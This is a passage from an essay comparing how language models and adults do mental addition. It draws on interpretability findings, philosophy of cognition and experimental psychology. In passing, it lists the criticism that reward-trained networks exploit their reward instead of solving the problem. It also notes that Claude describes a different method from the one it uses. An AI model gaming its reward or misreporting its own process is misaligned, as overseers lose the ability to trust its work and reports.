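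The thought experiment is plausible, but two clusters could form because of differences unrelated to addition, and they could also lie close together. The evidence from representations is more specific, since it concerns how models handle numbers, but it is also incomplete. Circles and helices are unfamiliar in that people don't notice them when they think about numbers, but this would be a reason to call them non-human only if people could notice how their own brains represent numbers.

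### The case that commentators misdescribe people

Buckner argues that people who compare humans with other systems often start from an inflated view of humans. In 2013, in work on animal minds, he named this bias anthropofabulation. People with this bias define a mental capacity by the form it takes in humans and exaggerate how well humans perform. He traces the exaggeration to introspection and cultural tradition, which make human thought seem rational, open to inspection and independent of its surroundings.

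His examples from animal research show how the bias can distort an experiment. In some comparisons of humans with chimpanzees, the humans sat on the lap of a familiar carer, while the chimpanzees faced strangers through Plexiglas. Researchers who assume that human performance doesn't depend on such support are likely to overlook this difference and attribute the result to intelligence.

Buckner's remedy is to examine human cognition as sceptically as deep neural networks. He applies it to four common criticisms of the networks: that they need too much data, that tiny changes to an image can make them misclassify it, that nobody can interpret their workings, and that networks trained with rewards learn to exploit the reward instead of solving the problem. His reply to the third criticism is the most relevant to addition, because it concerns what researchers find when they look inside a system.

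The criticism draws on activity maximisation, a technique in which researchers choose one unit inside an image-recognition network and adjust an image until the unit is as active as possible. The final image should show what the unit detects. For one of Google's networks, the images included "pig-snails" and "camel-birds", which resemble nothing that people are aware of detecting when they look at an animal. Such images can make the network's way of seeing seem alien.

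Buckner objects that this conclusion compares a measurement of a network with a person's introspection. Nobody can introspect the image that would most excite a single neuron in their visual cortex. A fair comparison would apply the same technique to a brain. When researchers did this with neurons in a live monkey, the resulting images were also chimeras. The strange images may therefore reflect the method, or something networks and primate brains share, so they are poor evidence that networks see in an alien way.

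He adds that people confuse the causes of a decision with the reasons that would justify it, because they suppose that introspection provides both. In one study he describes, researchers collected explanations from people playing the video game Frogger, then used them to explain a neural network's moves. These explanations had no causal connection with the network's decisions, but users found them more satisfying than the alternatives and liked the most causally accurate account least.

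The comparison between Claude and column addition has the same structure. But the monkey result shows only that networks and brains both look strange when studied with the same method, not that they work alike. Buckner says he is not trying to establish a deep similarity. His 2021 paper deals mainly with vision and games and leaves out language, so we can use it to decide how to compare language models with people, but not to predict what the comparison will find.

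The textbook baseline is also an imperfect example of anthropofabulation. Column addition always gives the right total if a person follows it correctly, so imagining that people run it in their heads may credit them with too much order and reliability. But if adults have quicker ways to add 36 and 59 in their heads, such as adding 60 and subtracting 1, the textbook baseline makes them look slower than they are.

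Equal scrutiny also weakens the argument from learning, at least for vision. We might count an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as one example. Buckner notes that human vision works at roughly ten to twelve frames a second, so ten minutes would give 6,000 to 7,200 views, and that the brain may replay experiences many times during sleep and daydreams. He concludes that it would be fairer to count tens of thousands of examples. It is less clear how to count examples this way for arithmetic, where the relevant examples are sums rather than views.

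The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, goes further and directly compares the internal machinery of people and models, in response to the claim that a language model is "just" a next-token predictor. According to predictive coding, an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain learns by trying to predict its next sensory input. Alexander considers this a close but inexact counterpart of predicting the next token. Yet a person doing a sum isn't thinking about predictions, or about survival and reproduction, which evolution selected the brain for. Similarly, he argues, prediction shaped a model's internal machinery, but that machinery can take almost any form.

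Alexander's example is a study by Anthropic of how Claude determines where to end a line of text, which requires tracking how many characters are already on the line. A separate feature for each of a hundred positions would take too many resources, and a single feature that grew stronger along the line would be too imprecise. As he understands the study, Claude represents the position on a six-dimensional helix as a compromise, and rotates the helix to make comparisons. He then looked for something similar in the brain and found research on cells that track location, whose activity traces a high-dimensional doughnut. He concludes that such low-level algorithms are "approximately equally creepy in humans and AIs", because similar learning processes produced both from similar materials.

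The evidence for this is thin. It consists of one finding about location, and Alexander says only that human thought "probably" involves something at least as weird as Claude's helices. Even if he is right, two mechanisms can be equally strange without being alike. He accepts that people and models will differ in some of their algorithms, and that some of the differences may be important. His argument therefore counts against calling circles non-human merely because they are weird, but someone who thinks human arithmetic doesn't use Claude's particular circles could agree with nearly all of it.

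### Difference and competence

Millière and Rathkopf ask what it would show about competence if people and models do add differently. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under fair testing conditions. Mechanistic chauvinism, which they sum up as "All cognitive kinds are human cognitive kinds," is their term for the tendency to treat any substantive difference from human strategy as evidence that a model's solution lacks generality, even when the model performs at least as well as the average person.

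In their own hypothetical example, a model has learned a general algorithm for addition instead of memorising a large set of sums, and people use a somewhat different algorithm. They argue that this difference alone is no reason to deny that the model is competent. In their view, competence depends on whether the model's strategy is robust and works for new problems, and a model could outperform people by a process quite unlike theirs.

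If real addition required carrying, then someone who adds 36 and 59 by adding 60 to 36 and subtracting 1 would not really be adding. Buckner similarly objects to critics who reserve the term "real learning" for cases in which the learner can demonstrate what it has learned from formal definitions. He points out that, by that standard, children do not really learn to walk or talk.

Millière and Rathkopf find the tendency in debates about grammar. Many linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky deny that language models have genuine competence in syntax, because they see the models as statistical word predictors with no internal knowledge of hierarchical rules. Millière and Rathkopf reply that models match human judgements of which sentences are acceptable, and that a growing body of research finds that they represent hierarchical syntax internally, even if they compute it differently from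 how linguistic theories propose. If competence means having the particular architecture that linguists attribute to people, then models lack it by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

This argument doesn't prove that any actual model is competent at addition. The imaginary model has learned a general algorithm, but it is an open question how far GPT-J or Llama has. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested numbers only up to 99 and found a break at 100, so it is unclear whether GPT-J's method carries over to larger numbers. If a model that used circles failed on larger numbers, the failure, not the use of circles, would be evidence that its competence was limited.

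A system with a sound method may still give wrong answers. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of small networks trained on modular addition. Partway through training, such a network may already contain a general method but still give wrong answers because answers it memorised earlier interfere. Its performance improves when further training removes the memorised answers. This complicates the argument in the LessWrong thread that unreliable addition reveals an inhuman method.

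They also consider the objection that human cognition is the right standard, since the only undisputed examples of language-based thinking are human and language models learn from data that humans produced. They answer that it depends on how researchers use the standard. Researchers have to start by looking for capacities they know from people, but they should treat these as what the philosopher Ali Boyle calls investigative kinds, templates that guide a search without setting conditions that everything found must meet. Whether a model has a given competence should remain an empirical question, so a definition can't require a biological brain. As evidence accumulates, researchers may develop new categories that suit machines better than the ones they started with.

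This is a good answer to whether a model can add, but it doesn't help with whether the model adds as people do, because that question explicitly compares the model with people. There are practical reasons to ask it. The person who started the LessWrong thread was worried about how models would behave in unusual conditions, and two systems that agree on ordinary sums may disagree on unusual ones if their methods differ. Knowing how a model's method differs from people's can therefore help predict its mistakes, even if the difference doesn't make the model less competent.

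Mechanistic chauvinism is also rare among writers who call the addition results strange. They generally accept that the models can add, and often admire the method. Goodfire's researchers, for instance, describe Llama's reuse of its addition module as efficient and elegant.

### Whether anyone knows enough

In the LessWrong thread, one commenter rejected the question as premature, writing that we don't understand the true algorithms of either models or people well enough to argue about how alien models are, beyond basic observations. As an example of such an observation, the commenter said that people have an internal state that carries over from moment to moment without passing through language, which many language models lack. The commenter also doubted that the hypothesis was defined well enough to argue about. Someone else complained that the meaning of the shoggoth image shifts during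 debates, from the claim that models are psychopathic to the claim that they think differently from people, and recommended examining such claims one at a time.

Agnosticism about models was more reasonable in March 2024 than it is now, because most studies of addition in large models came later. Those studies leave gaps, but they rule out some simple accounts, such as the idea that the models merely look up whole sums in a memorised table. Agnosticism about people is harder to assess, because the thread contains almost no discussion of research on human arithmetic. If the agnostic is right that we don't know how people add, this undermines the textbook baseline as much as it undermines any claim of similarity, because we then can't assert that people carry ones.

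### What published accounts assume about people

The claim that writers use textbook procedures as their baseline needs to be checked against particular texts. The table covers six accounts, which are mostly written for general readers and are not a representative sample of the field.

| Source | What people do, on this account | Support for the claim about people | Is the charge fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
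| TechSpot | Add the ones and carry the ten | The method schools teach | Yes, for addition |
| IAIFI's summary of Kantamneni and Tegmark | Mention carrying, place values and perhaps counting on fingers | None | Yes |
| Goodfire | Go through the months one by one or picture them in a circle | None | No, though it guesses at what people do |
| Anthropic's plain-language post | Learn longhand addition at school | None, but it makes no claim about mental arithmetic | No |
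| Anthropic's technical paper | Memorise one-digit sums and use "standard algorithms" | None | In part |
| Alexander | Recite the order of operations and carry the one | None for arithmetic | In part |

The IAIFI text is the clearest case. Its writer begins with what people would mention if asked to add 47 and 38, and soon concludes that models don't add "the way we do", without any evidence that people actually add the way they say they do. Yet the writer explains the models' method with a sum that people often do, advancing four hours from three o'clock to reach seven. Kantamneni and Tegmark don't make this mistake, because they present the helix and the Clock without comparing them with human arithmetic. They call the cycles in the models' activity "initially surprising" but sensible.

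TechSpot deserves milder criticism because it called Anthropic's findings in general "inhuman," and addition was only one of them. The comparison with the school method therefore supports only part of its claim.

Goodfire's researchers do not mention column addition, and they say only that they "suspect" a difference. But they suggest just two ways a person might count six months on from August, and leave out an obvious third. Anyone who writes dates in figures could add 6 to 8 and subtract 12, which is roughly what Llama does. It would take an experiment to find out how many people do this. The researchers also say that circles probably seem "like an alien solution", then point out that mathematicians commonly break things down into cycles in this way. This makes circles less exotic, but it doesn't show that brains use them for sums.

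Goodfire's researchers make their most interesting human comparison in a footnote. To explain why Llama might need small circles as well as large ones, they note that large circles are imprecise and refer readers to Weber's law, the finding that the smallest difference people can detect between two quantities grows in proportion to the quantities. For example, 10 and 11 are easier to tell apart than 90 and 91. The parallel is loose, because neighbouring numbers on a circle of period 100 are equally far apart all the way round. Still, the footnote refers to something psychologists have measured in people, which none of the other accounts does for numbers.

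The charge is unfair to Anthropic's post, which offers the longhand method only as a guess about Claude. The post also mentions that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how human brains work.

The wording of Anthropic's technical paper is more mixed. Its researchers grant one substantial similarity, a memorised table of one-digit sums. Both Claude and a person who carries get the final 5 of the answer from knowing that 6 and 9 make 15. The contrast with "standard algorithms" is therefore limited to how Claude gets the 9 in front, and the researchers offer no evidence that people use these algorithms in their heads.

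Alexander argues that models are less alien than people think, yet he too describes a person doing maths as "carrying the one", so the textbook baseline evidently comes easily to people on both sides. His claim is weaker than IAIFI's because he is describing conscious thought rather than the processes underneath, but people's conscious methods also vary, and he cites nothing about them.

This criticism does not apply to Millière and Rathkopf's example, because they only suppose that people use a different algorithm. In their conclusion, however, they write that some robust mechanisms in models differ from "the ones humans typically use". Supporting that claim for addition would require evidence about how people add, which the other accounts lack.

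### What the disagreement turns on

Knowing how adults add two-digit numbers in their heads would settle much of the dispute. If most work from right to left and carry, TechSpot and the IAIFI writer reached the right conclusion without evidence, and the complaint that they misdescribe people is wrong about addition. If most recall, estimate or rearrange the numbers, we learn little about whether Claude's method is human by contrasting it with column addition.

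Even then, a resemblance might not hold under a more detailed description. "Estimates the total and works out the last digit" could describe both Claude and a person. But the person might do these one after the other, while Claude does them in parallel, and the person's estimate might not involve anything like a circle. Someone who thinks models are foreign could accept the broad resemblance but argue that the details matter more. Under Buckner's principle of equal scrutiny, the details about people would then have to come from measurements of people, not from what they notice about themselves.

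The three views also differ on the value of self-reports. If people can report accurately how they add, interviews are good evidence of the methods they use. If they can't, Claude resembles them when it gets 95 by one method and describes another. Buckner cites experiments in which people readily justified choices they had never made. But he also accepts that people who think aloud during a task can give useful information about what they are attending to, which he distinguishes from justifying a decision afterwards. The reliability of a report about 36 + 59 may therefore depend on when and how researchers ask for it.

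Arithmetic could also be a special case, because schools teach an explicit procedure for it that is easy to mistake for the way people think. Reading is a useful second test. Many children learn to read by sounding out letters, while language models take in text as tokens that often span whole words. The LessWrong commenter who blamed tokens for bad arithmetic also blamed them for bad spelling. If skilled readers no longer work through words letter by letter, then sounding out letters is a misleading standard for human reading, as the textbook procedure may be for human arithmetic. But reading could provide better evidence of a real difference than addition does if skilled readers still depend on letters in ways that models don't.

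## How adults add in their heads

Psychologists study mental addition by timing people's answers, counting their mistakes, asking them to say their intermediate results aloud, and giving them a second task to do while they add. These methods can rule out some accounts of how people add, including parts of the textbook procedure.

### One-digit sums

People are slower and make more mistakes when they add larger single digits, which psychologists call the problem-size effect. Column addition doesn't predict that 4 + 5 will take longer than 2 + 3, since each is one step without a carry, and it doesn't specify how a person carries out that step.

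The traditional explanation is fact retrieval, which means recalling a stored answer instead of working it out. Chen and Campbell (2017) defend this view in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*. Children begin by counting and gradually build a network of memorised sums, until they can recall most answers directly. Larger sums could be slower because the memories are weaker, or because similar sums interfere with each other.

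But adults also work out some one-digit sums. *Decade effects in mental addition* (Neth and Payne, 2025) cites 1990s research by LeFevre and colleagues, who found that adults are more likely to count instead of recalling the answer when the total exceeds 10. People also often split such sums at ten, solving 6 + 7 as 6 + 4 = 10 and then 10 + 3 = 13.

Mixing methods could by itself produce part of the problem-size effect. Suppose a woman always recalls the answer to 3 + 4, which takes her 0.8 seconds. For 9 + 6, she recalls the answer in 0.8 seconds half the time and works it out in 1.6 seconds the other half. Her average for 9 + 6 is then 1.2 seconds, even though she recalls both answers equally fast.

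Adults differ in how much they rely on recall. *Group differences in adult simple arithmetic* describes a group of "perfectionists", who recalled answers much less often when they could choose their method than when they had no choice. They evidently knew many of the facts but preferred to work out the answers. Another group recalled fewer correct answers in both conditions. Familiarity also plays a part. After people in Metcalfe (2010) practised sums such as 3 + 4 and 6 + 9, they reported recalling the answer to 4 + 6 more often, although they hadn't practised it.

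Psychologists also disagree about the smallest sums. Since 2013 Catherine Thevenot, Pierre Barrouillet and their colleagues have argued that adults count even when they add 3 and 2, but so quickly that they mistake it for recall. Their evidence, which Chen and Campbell review, comes from answer times. In one data set, 92 adults each solved the 16 sums from 1 + 1 to 4 + 4 six times. When the two numbers were different, each extra unit in the total added about 20 milliseconds to the answer time, as it would if people took one quick step per unit.

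A larger experiment in 2016 tested 90 adults on all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9 and asked how they had solved each one. Of these adults, 51 said they had recalled nearly all the answers up to 10. When they added two different numbers no larger than 4, they took 46 milliseconds longer for each extra unit in the total. For slightly larger sums, such as 5 + 3, the total made no reliable difference. The researchers proposed that a person adding 3 and 2 mentally steps through 1, 2, 3 and then 4, 5, so the time depends on the total. They concluded that this rapid counting works only for numbers up to 4, because people can attend to about four items at once.

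Chen and Campbell think the data fit this model badly. Under the model, 4 + 1 and 3 + 2 should both take five steps, but the 51 people who mostly relied on recall were 48 milliseconds faster on 4 + 1. The statistical test for this difference is approximate because its margin of error comes from the full group of 90. They also found no break in answer times at 4. Excluding sums that include a 1, times rose in an almost perfectly straight line for totals from 5 to 8, even though some of those sums, such as 2 + 6, include a number too large for the proposed counting process. They find it odd, too, that adults would automate counting through both numbers, since children usually abandon this for counting up from the larger one. An older model, in which memories of related sums interfere with each other, predicts the times closely.

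People who practise counting through the alphabet to solve "B + 4" also get faster at "B + 2", because the longer count includes the shorter one. In three experiments with 108 people, Chen found no such transfer from 4 + 3 to 4 + 2 or 4 + 1, although people did get faster at the sums they repeated. We would expect this if people remember each answer separately.

The evidence therefore favours recall for most small sums, though the two accounts are compatible. *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) describes a simulated learner that uses either counting or recall, whichever it predicts will be faster. Practice strengthens its memories but also speeds up its counting, so both methods can remain in use. The model reproduced results from adults who learned alphabet sums over three weeks, including the surprising finding that they memorised larger problems earlier than smaller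 ones. Counting through a larger problem takes longer, so recalling its answer saves more time.

### Four ways to add 36 and 59

With two-digit numbers, people have more ways to organise the calculation. In *Complex Mental Arithmetic*, Nys and Content (2010) asked young adults to solve such sums and say the result of each step as they went. Someone who answers 48 + 25 with "60, 13, 73" has added the tens, then the units, and then the two totals, while someone who says "68, 73" has added 20 to 48 and then 5.

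The participants were 50 French-speaking students in Brussels, and every sum required a carry. Nys and Content could assign almost 98% of the spoken sequences to one of four strategies. The table shows how each strategy works for 36 + 59.

| Strategy | Steps | Share of sums | Students who used it at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens and units | 30 + 50 = 80; 6 + 9 = 15; 80 + 15 = 95 | 34.9% | 28 |
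| Aggregation | 36 + 50 = 86; 86 + 9 = 95, or 59 + 30 = 89; 89 + 6 = 95 | 24.9% | 19 |
| Rounding | 36 + 60 = 96; 96 − 1 = 95 | 23.7% | 20 |
| Mental pen-and-paper | 6 + 9 = 15, keep 5 and carry 1; 1 + 3 + 5 = 9; 95 | 14.3% | 11 |

The students used column addition in their heads for about one sum in seven. Most never used it, but six used it for every sum. Of the four methods, it would be the least likely for one of these students to use to add 36 and 59.

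However, the most common strategy, adding the tens and units separately, is a lot like column addition. Both methods split the two numbers by place value and require knowing that 6 + 9 = 15. But a person using this strategy starts with the tens and adds 15 to 80, instead of starting with the units and carrying a one. The students used one of these two methods for about half of the sums. For the other half, they kept one number whole and adjusted it.

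Lemaire and Callies also found, in *Children's strategies in complex arithmetic*, that adults and children solving sums such as 27 + 48 split both numbers more often than they split only one. For subtraction, they used the two approaches equally often.

The students in Brussels adapted their strategies to the numbers in each sum. Each sum appeared in both orders, such as 48 + 25 and 25 + 48, to show whether people simply start with the number on the left. Students started from the larger number 96% of the time when they rounded and 74% of the time when they used aggregation. For 36 + 59, that means rounding 59 up to 60 or, with aggregation, adding 30 to 59. When the larger number was on the right, the students took about 0.2 seconds longer to say their first result, perhaps because they were reorganising the sum. They also rounded slightly more often when the two numbers were more than 40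 apart (26% of sums, compared with 21%).

People who start from the larger number have to compare the two numbers before calculating, a step column addition never requires. The last digits also affect which number people start from. In this experiment the larger number always had the larger last digit, and in a statistical analysis, the sizes of the numbers and of their last digits both mattered. People start from the larger number less often when its last digit is the smaller one, as in 45 + 28.

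Students who did better on a separate test of arithmetic word problems tended to use column addition less (a correlation of −0.45) and the two strategies that keep one number whole somewhat more (0.31). Nys and Content point out that schooling or culture could explain these correlations. Still, in this group, the textbook baseline of column addition best described the students who were weaker at arithmetic.

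These results depend on people's own reports of how they added. Having to report each step might lead people to choose methods that are easy to put into words, and people can say only one result at a time, even if they work out several in parallel. But eye tracking gives such reports some independent support. In *Eye movement correlates of younger and older adults' strategies for complex addition*, Green, Lemaire and Dufau tracked people's eyes as they added three-digit numbers. When people could choose between two strategies, their eye movements matched the one they reported using.

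### Round numbers

Rounding 59 to 60 creates extra work because the person has to subtract 1 at the end. Neth and Payne measured how much people gain from round numbers by giving 21 students at Cardiff University lists of one-digit numbers to add in their heads. The numbers appeared one at a time. Students pressed a key to see the next number and typed only the final total, so the time between key presses shows how long each addition took.

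The average times depended heavily on where the running total stood in relation to the tens.

- Adding to a round number, as in 10 + 5, took 638 milliseconds.
- Reaching a round number, as in 15 + 5, took 823 milliseconds.
- Staying between round numbers, as in 15 + 4, took 935 milliseconds.
- Passing a round number, as in 15 + 6, took 1,298 milliseconds.

The problem-size effect can't explain why people solve 15 + 5 faster than 15 + 4, because 5 is larger than 4. It probably contributes to the long times for sums like 15 + 6, where the added digits were larger on average. But in a statistical model, whether the sum fell short of, reached or passed the next multiple of ten explained far more of the variation in times than the size of the added digit did.

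Column addition explains some of this pattern. Adding 5 to 10 is easy because it only replaces a 0 with a 5, and 15 + 6 is harder because it requires a carry. But 15 + 5 requires a carry too, so someone using column addition should find it harder than 15 + 4, not easier. Neth and Payne suggest that people get a lot of practice at reaching round numbers because they stop at them partway through other sums. For example, someone who solves 15 + 6 as 15 + 5 + 1 also practices 15 + 5.

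In a second experiment, the same students saw two numbers at a time and could add them in either order. If the running total was 15 and the screen showed 4 and then 5, they could save time by adding the 5 first to reach 20. They were almost as fast in this case as when the 5 came first, and much faster than when neither number led to a round total, so they must often have swapped the numbers. But they gained no speed when it took both numbers to reach a round total, as in 15 + 2 + 3. Neth and Payne infer that people look for round totals more because they make the next addition easy than because they are easy to reach.

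The experiments date from 2003 and tested only a few students, almost all of them studying psychology. The students added one digit at a time to a running total, so the results don't show how often people use round numbers when adding 36 and 59. But they do show that adults arrange a calculation to suit themselves, even when each step takes only about a second.

### Does carrying depend on size?

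People take longer and make more mistakes when a sum requires a carry, which psychologists call the carry effect. This seems at first to suggest that people add column by column, with the carry as an extra step. If they do, a carry should add about the same amount of time and error whether the total is large or small.

In *To carry or not to carry--is this the question?*, Klein and colleagues (2010) varied the need for a carry and the size of the total independently. They found that the carry effect changed with the size of the numbers, and concluded that carrying involves processing how large the numbers are as well as applying a procedure to their digits.

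A brain-imaging experiment with the same problems gives only partial support. Klein, Willmes and colleagues (2010), in *Categorical and continuous*, analysed the responses of 16 men who chose between two possible answers to each sum. Carry problems were again harder, as were problems with larger totals, but this time the effect of carrying on response times and errors did not depend on the size of the total.

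Both experiments suggest that the difficulty of a sum increases gradually with its units digits. For example, 17 + 39 is harder than 24 + 37 because 7 + 9 is more than 4 + 7, even though both sums require a carry and have similar totals. In the imaging experiment, each increase of 1 in the sum of the units digits added about 44 milliseconds. Once the researchers accounted for this, knowing whether a sum required a carry did not significantly improve their predictions. But a sum requires a carry whenever its units digits add up to 10 or more, so the two factors overlap heavily, and the analysis doesn't show that carrying adds no difficulty of its own.

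The gradual increase isn't strong evidence against column addition either. Someone using that procedure still has to add 7 and 9, and because of the problem-size effect, this should take longer than adding 4 and 7. But the increase does show that the number of written steps is a poor guide to mental effort.

In the imaging experiment, half of the wrong answers differed from the correct answer by 2 and half by 10. The men found it harder to reject an answer that was off by 10, which should have been easier if they were comparing the options with a rough estimate of the total. Perhaps they worked out the last digit first and rejected any answer that didn't match, which would usually eliminate an answer that was off by 2 but never one that was off by 10. That fits column addition better than estimation, although people might behave differently when they have to produce an answer instead of choosing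 one.

### Rejecting answers without finishing the sum

People can also reject some false answers with simple rules. An even number plus an odd number is always odd, so 36 + 59 can't be 94. In experiments by Krueger in the 1980s, people rejected false sums that broke this odd-even rule faster than false sums that obeyed it. They seem to notice that an answer has the wrong parity before they work out the right answer, or without working it out at all.

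Multiplication has a similar rule for fives. A whole number multiplied by 5 always ends in 0 or 5, so 5 × 7 can't be 34. Lemaire and Reder reported in 1999 that people are quicker to reject products that break this rule or the odd-even rule for products. Adding 5 has no equivalent rule, since 5 + 7 ends in 2, so the result for fives is evidence about shortcuts in arithmetic generally, not about how people add.

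These effects are well enough established that psychologists design experiments to avoid them. Klein and colleagues used wrong answers that were off by 2 or 10, partly because changing a sum by an even number doesn't change whether it is odd or even. The men therefore couldn't spot a wrong answer by checking whether it was odd or even.

The experiments show that when someone shows people an answer, they can use partial information about it. This doesn't establish that people use whether numbers are odd or even to arrive at 95, because a person could calculate 95 by column addition and still notice immediately that 94 looks wrong.

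### The case for step-by-step calculation

Some of the best evidence that people calculate in sequence comes from experiments on working memory, the limited capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Column addition without paper relies heavily on working memory, so a second mental task should disrupt it more than it would disrupt recalling the whole answer or seeing that 95 was about right.

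People get worse at adding when they have to do another task that requires them to control their attention, especially when the sum requires a carry. Repeating words aloud, which makes it harder to rehearse numbers silently, also increases errors on carry problems. Kalaman and LeFevre reported in 2007 that a memory load impairs exact addition more than approximate addition, and carry problems more than others. People evidently need to remember intermediate results to get the exact answer, and they can estimate with less effort.

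Other results suggest that carrying is a distinct part of adding. Sums are harder with more carries or when a carry is larger than 1, which can happen when adding more than two numbers. Extended practice makes carrying easier but does little to improve recall of one-digit facts. When people check a proposed answer to a sum such as 18 + 27, their eye movements suggest that they add the units early and recognise from the result that they need to carry.

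This is good evidence against the idea that adults simply estimate the total or recall it whole. It is weaker evidence for column addition, because most of the other strategies also require people to remember intermediate results. Someone who adds the tens and units separately has to remember 80 while adding 6 and 9, then add 15 to 80. In 36 + 52, which has no carry, the last step is only 80 + 8. Someone who rounds has to remember to subtract 1. A carry can therefore make a sum harder even for someone who never carries a one the way schools teach.

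### Schooling, language and culture

The percentages from Brussels describe students, most of whom went to school in Belgium or France. People who learned other methods or are of a different age could have different habits. In the study by Green and colleagues, older adults chose between strategies less adaptively than younger ones and made more errors, but were not significantly slower.

Language can also affect which steps are easy. Neth and Payne describe research on Basque, in which the word for 35 means "twenty and fifteen". Basque speakers add 20 and 15 faster than 25 and 10, even when they see and enter the numbers as digits. English speakers, whose word for 35 combines thirty and five, don't have this advantage.

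Skilled abacus users, who can calculate by imagining the beads, are the clearest exception to any general account of how people add. According to research on Chinese experts cited by Neth and Payne, the time they take depends on how many moves the abacus would require, and they make errors that correspond to misplaced beads. These experts follow a learned procedure step by step, but it is not column addition on paper. Their training evidently changed how they calculate, so we can't assume that what schools teach has no effect on how people add in their heads.

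### A model that adds by columns

Psychologists have detailed models of how people add one-digit numbers, but far fewer of how they add longer ones. When Lozano Iglesias, Spitzer and colleagues published *Towards a curriculum for neural networks to simulate symbolic arithmetic* in 2025, they knew of no other neural network that simulated human multi-digit arithmetic.

Their network is much smaller than a language model, and they designed it to follow the school procedure. It receives two two-digit numbers as four separate digits. One module learns to give the last digit of the sum of two digits, so 5 + 7 gives 2, and another learns whether there is a carry. A third learns to combine their results. For 35 + 47, the network should take the 2 from the units, add 3 + 4 to get 7, add the carried 1 and produce 82.

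The researchers trained some versions of the network on one-digit sums first, and others on everything at once. Only the first group learned two-digit addition. Like people, these networks made more mistakes on sums with carries and on sums with larger totals.

This shows that a system that adds by columns can produce both effects. It doesn't show that people add that way, because the researchers built the column method into the network and did not compare it with a network that used rounding or aggregation. They also trained the network on small sums more often than large ones, to match how often people encounter them, which may explain the size effect. The differences between problem types shrank as training continued, whereas the carry effect persists in adults, most of whom have had years of practice.

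The network also adds differently from a child working on paper. It processes the tens and the units in parallel, then combines the results in one step. That works for 35 + 47, but the final step only multiplies the earlier results by fixed weights and adds them up, so it can't properly handle a carry that causes another carry. In 36 + 65, the carried 1 turns 9 tens into 10, which should produce a carry into the hundreds. The test problems all had totals below 100, so none required a second carry.

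Psychologists can adopt the textbook baseline too. The researchers describe the school algorithm as the one "typically performed by humans", citing the carry effect and evidence that people process tens and units separately. This is better support than memories of school, but it also fits the tens-and-units strategy, which the students in Brussels used more than twice as often as column addition.

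### How wrong the textbook baseline is

For one-digit sums, the textbook account is more incomplete than wrong, because it leaves out how people find the answer. Adults add digits such as 6 and 9 mostly by recall, but they sometimes count or use 10 as an intermediate step. Psychologists have studied this part of mental addition the most.

If the Brussels students are typical, the textbook procedure is a wrong description of how most people add two-digit numbers most of the time. It is right that people often separate tens from units, that a carry makes a sum harder and that people have to remember intermediate results. Its main errors are the fixed order from right to left and the use of one method by everyone for every sum. Premise 2 of the argument that Claude's method is non-human was that people get 95 by column addition. Some do, but the premise is false as a generalization about these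 students.

The answer for longer sums is less certain. Green and colleagues studied how people carried out two strategies for three-digit sums, but there are no figures like those from Brussels for how often adults freely choose each method. Column addition is attractive because it reduces any sum to one-digit additions, but adding 48,276 and 35,957 this way takes nine of them, including four for carries. It also produces the digits of 84,233 in the reverse of the order in which people say them, so the person has to remember them all until the end.

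To add 48,276 and 35,957 mentally, it may be easier to add 48,000 and 35,000 to get 83,000, then 276 and 957 to get 1,233, and combine the two for 84,233. Most people would probably use paper or a calculator instead. The textbook procedure describes how people add most accurately when they work on paper.

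## What brain studies show about human arithmetic

Answer times and self-reports are indirect evidence of what happens between seeing 36 + 59 and saying 95, and brain researchers can observe more of it. Much of their work on arithmetic builds on the triple-code model, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposed in 1992. In this model, people represent numbers in three connected forms and use different forms for different tasks.

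### Three codes for a number

The table follows the account that Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025) give in *The role of the intraparietal sulcus in numeracy*.

| Code | The number 36 | Uses | Proposed location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual digit code | A 3 followed by a 6 | Reading and writing digits, calculating with longer numbers, telling odd from even | The underside of the brain towards the back, on both sides |
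| Verbal code | The words "thirty-six" | Counting, recalling memorised facts | Language areas of the left hemisphere |
| Magnitude code | An approximate size | Comparing and estimating quantities | The intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe, on both sides |

Under the model, someone who multiplies 6 by 9 converts the digits into words, and "six times nine" brings up the memorised answer "fifty-four". She doesn't need to consider how large the numbers are. *Numerical cognition* (Faye, Jacquin-Courtois and colleagues, 2019) therefore lists only two predicted locations for multiplication: the left hemisphere's language areas and the left angular gyrus, which is close to the intraparietal sulcus.

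To estimate 36 + 59, a person would convert each number into an approximate size and combine the two, getting something like "a bit under a hundred". Estimating this way relies on the magnitude code, which is less precise for larger numbers, in line with Weber's law.

In the model, the visual digit code handles operations on numbers with more than one digit, so it has a large role in producing the exact answer. Smaller sums within the problem, such as 6 + 9, would draw on memorised facts in the verbal code, and the predicted areas for one-digit addition also include the intraparietal sulcus. So the model does not imply that people reach 95 by approximation, even though the magnitude code is central to it. It is also compatible with starting from either the units or the tens, since a person has to keep the digits in their places either way.

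In 2003 Dehaene and colleagues extended the model by assigning separate roles to three areas of the parietal lobe. The intraparietal sulcus still handled quantity, while the left angular gyrus handled memorised facts. The posterior superior parietal lobule directed attention along a mental number line.

### Tests of the model

Brain imaging broadly supports the model's account of magnitude. Faye and colleagues combined 28 imaging studies and found activity in the intraparietal sulcus on both sides of the brain, whether people worked with symbols or with quantities such as groups of dots. They also describe an experiment in which people learned new multiplication facts. Activity shifted from the intraparietal sulcus to the left angular gyrus, as we would expect if people stopped calculating the answers and began to recall them. But the left angular gyrus was also active in tasks without symbols,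 where there are no memorised facts to recall, so activity there is weak evidence of recall.

*Examining the Triple Code Model in numerical cognition* (Skagenholt, Träff and colleagues, 2018) tested all three codes in one experiment with 46 adults. It used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Participants chose the larger of two digits, two number words or two clouds of dots. As a control task, participants picked the capital letter from a pair.

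The results matched the model only in part. As expected, one spot on the underside of the brain responded more to digits than to words or dots, but it was tiny and appeared only after the researchers widened their search. Number words activated two of the four language areas the researchers had predicted. Surprisingly, dots did not activate the intraparietal sulcus significantly more than letters did, even though the model places the magnitude code there. But in all three formats, the left intraparietal sulcus was more active when the two numbers were close together, like 5 and 6, than when they were far apart. Participants didn't have to calculate anything, so the experiment tests where the codes are, but not how the brain moves between them to do a sum.

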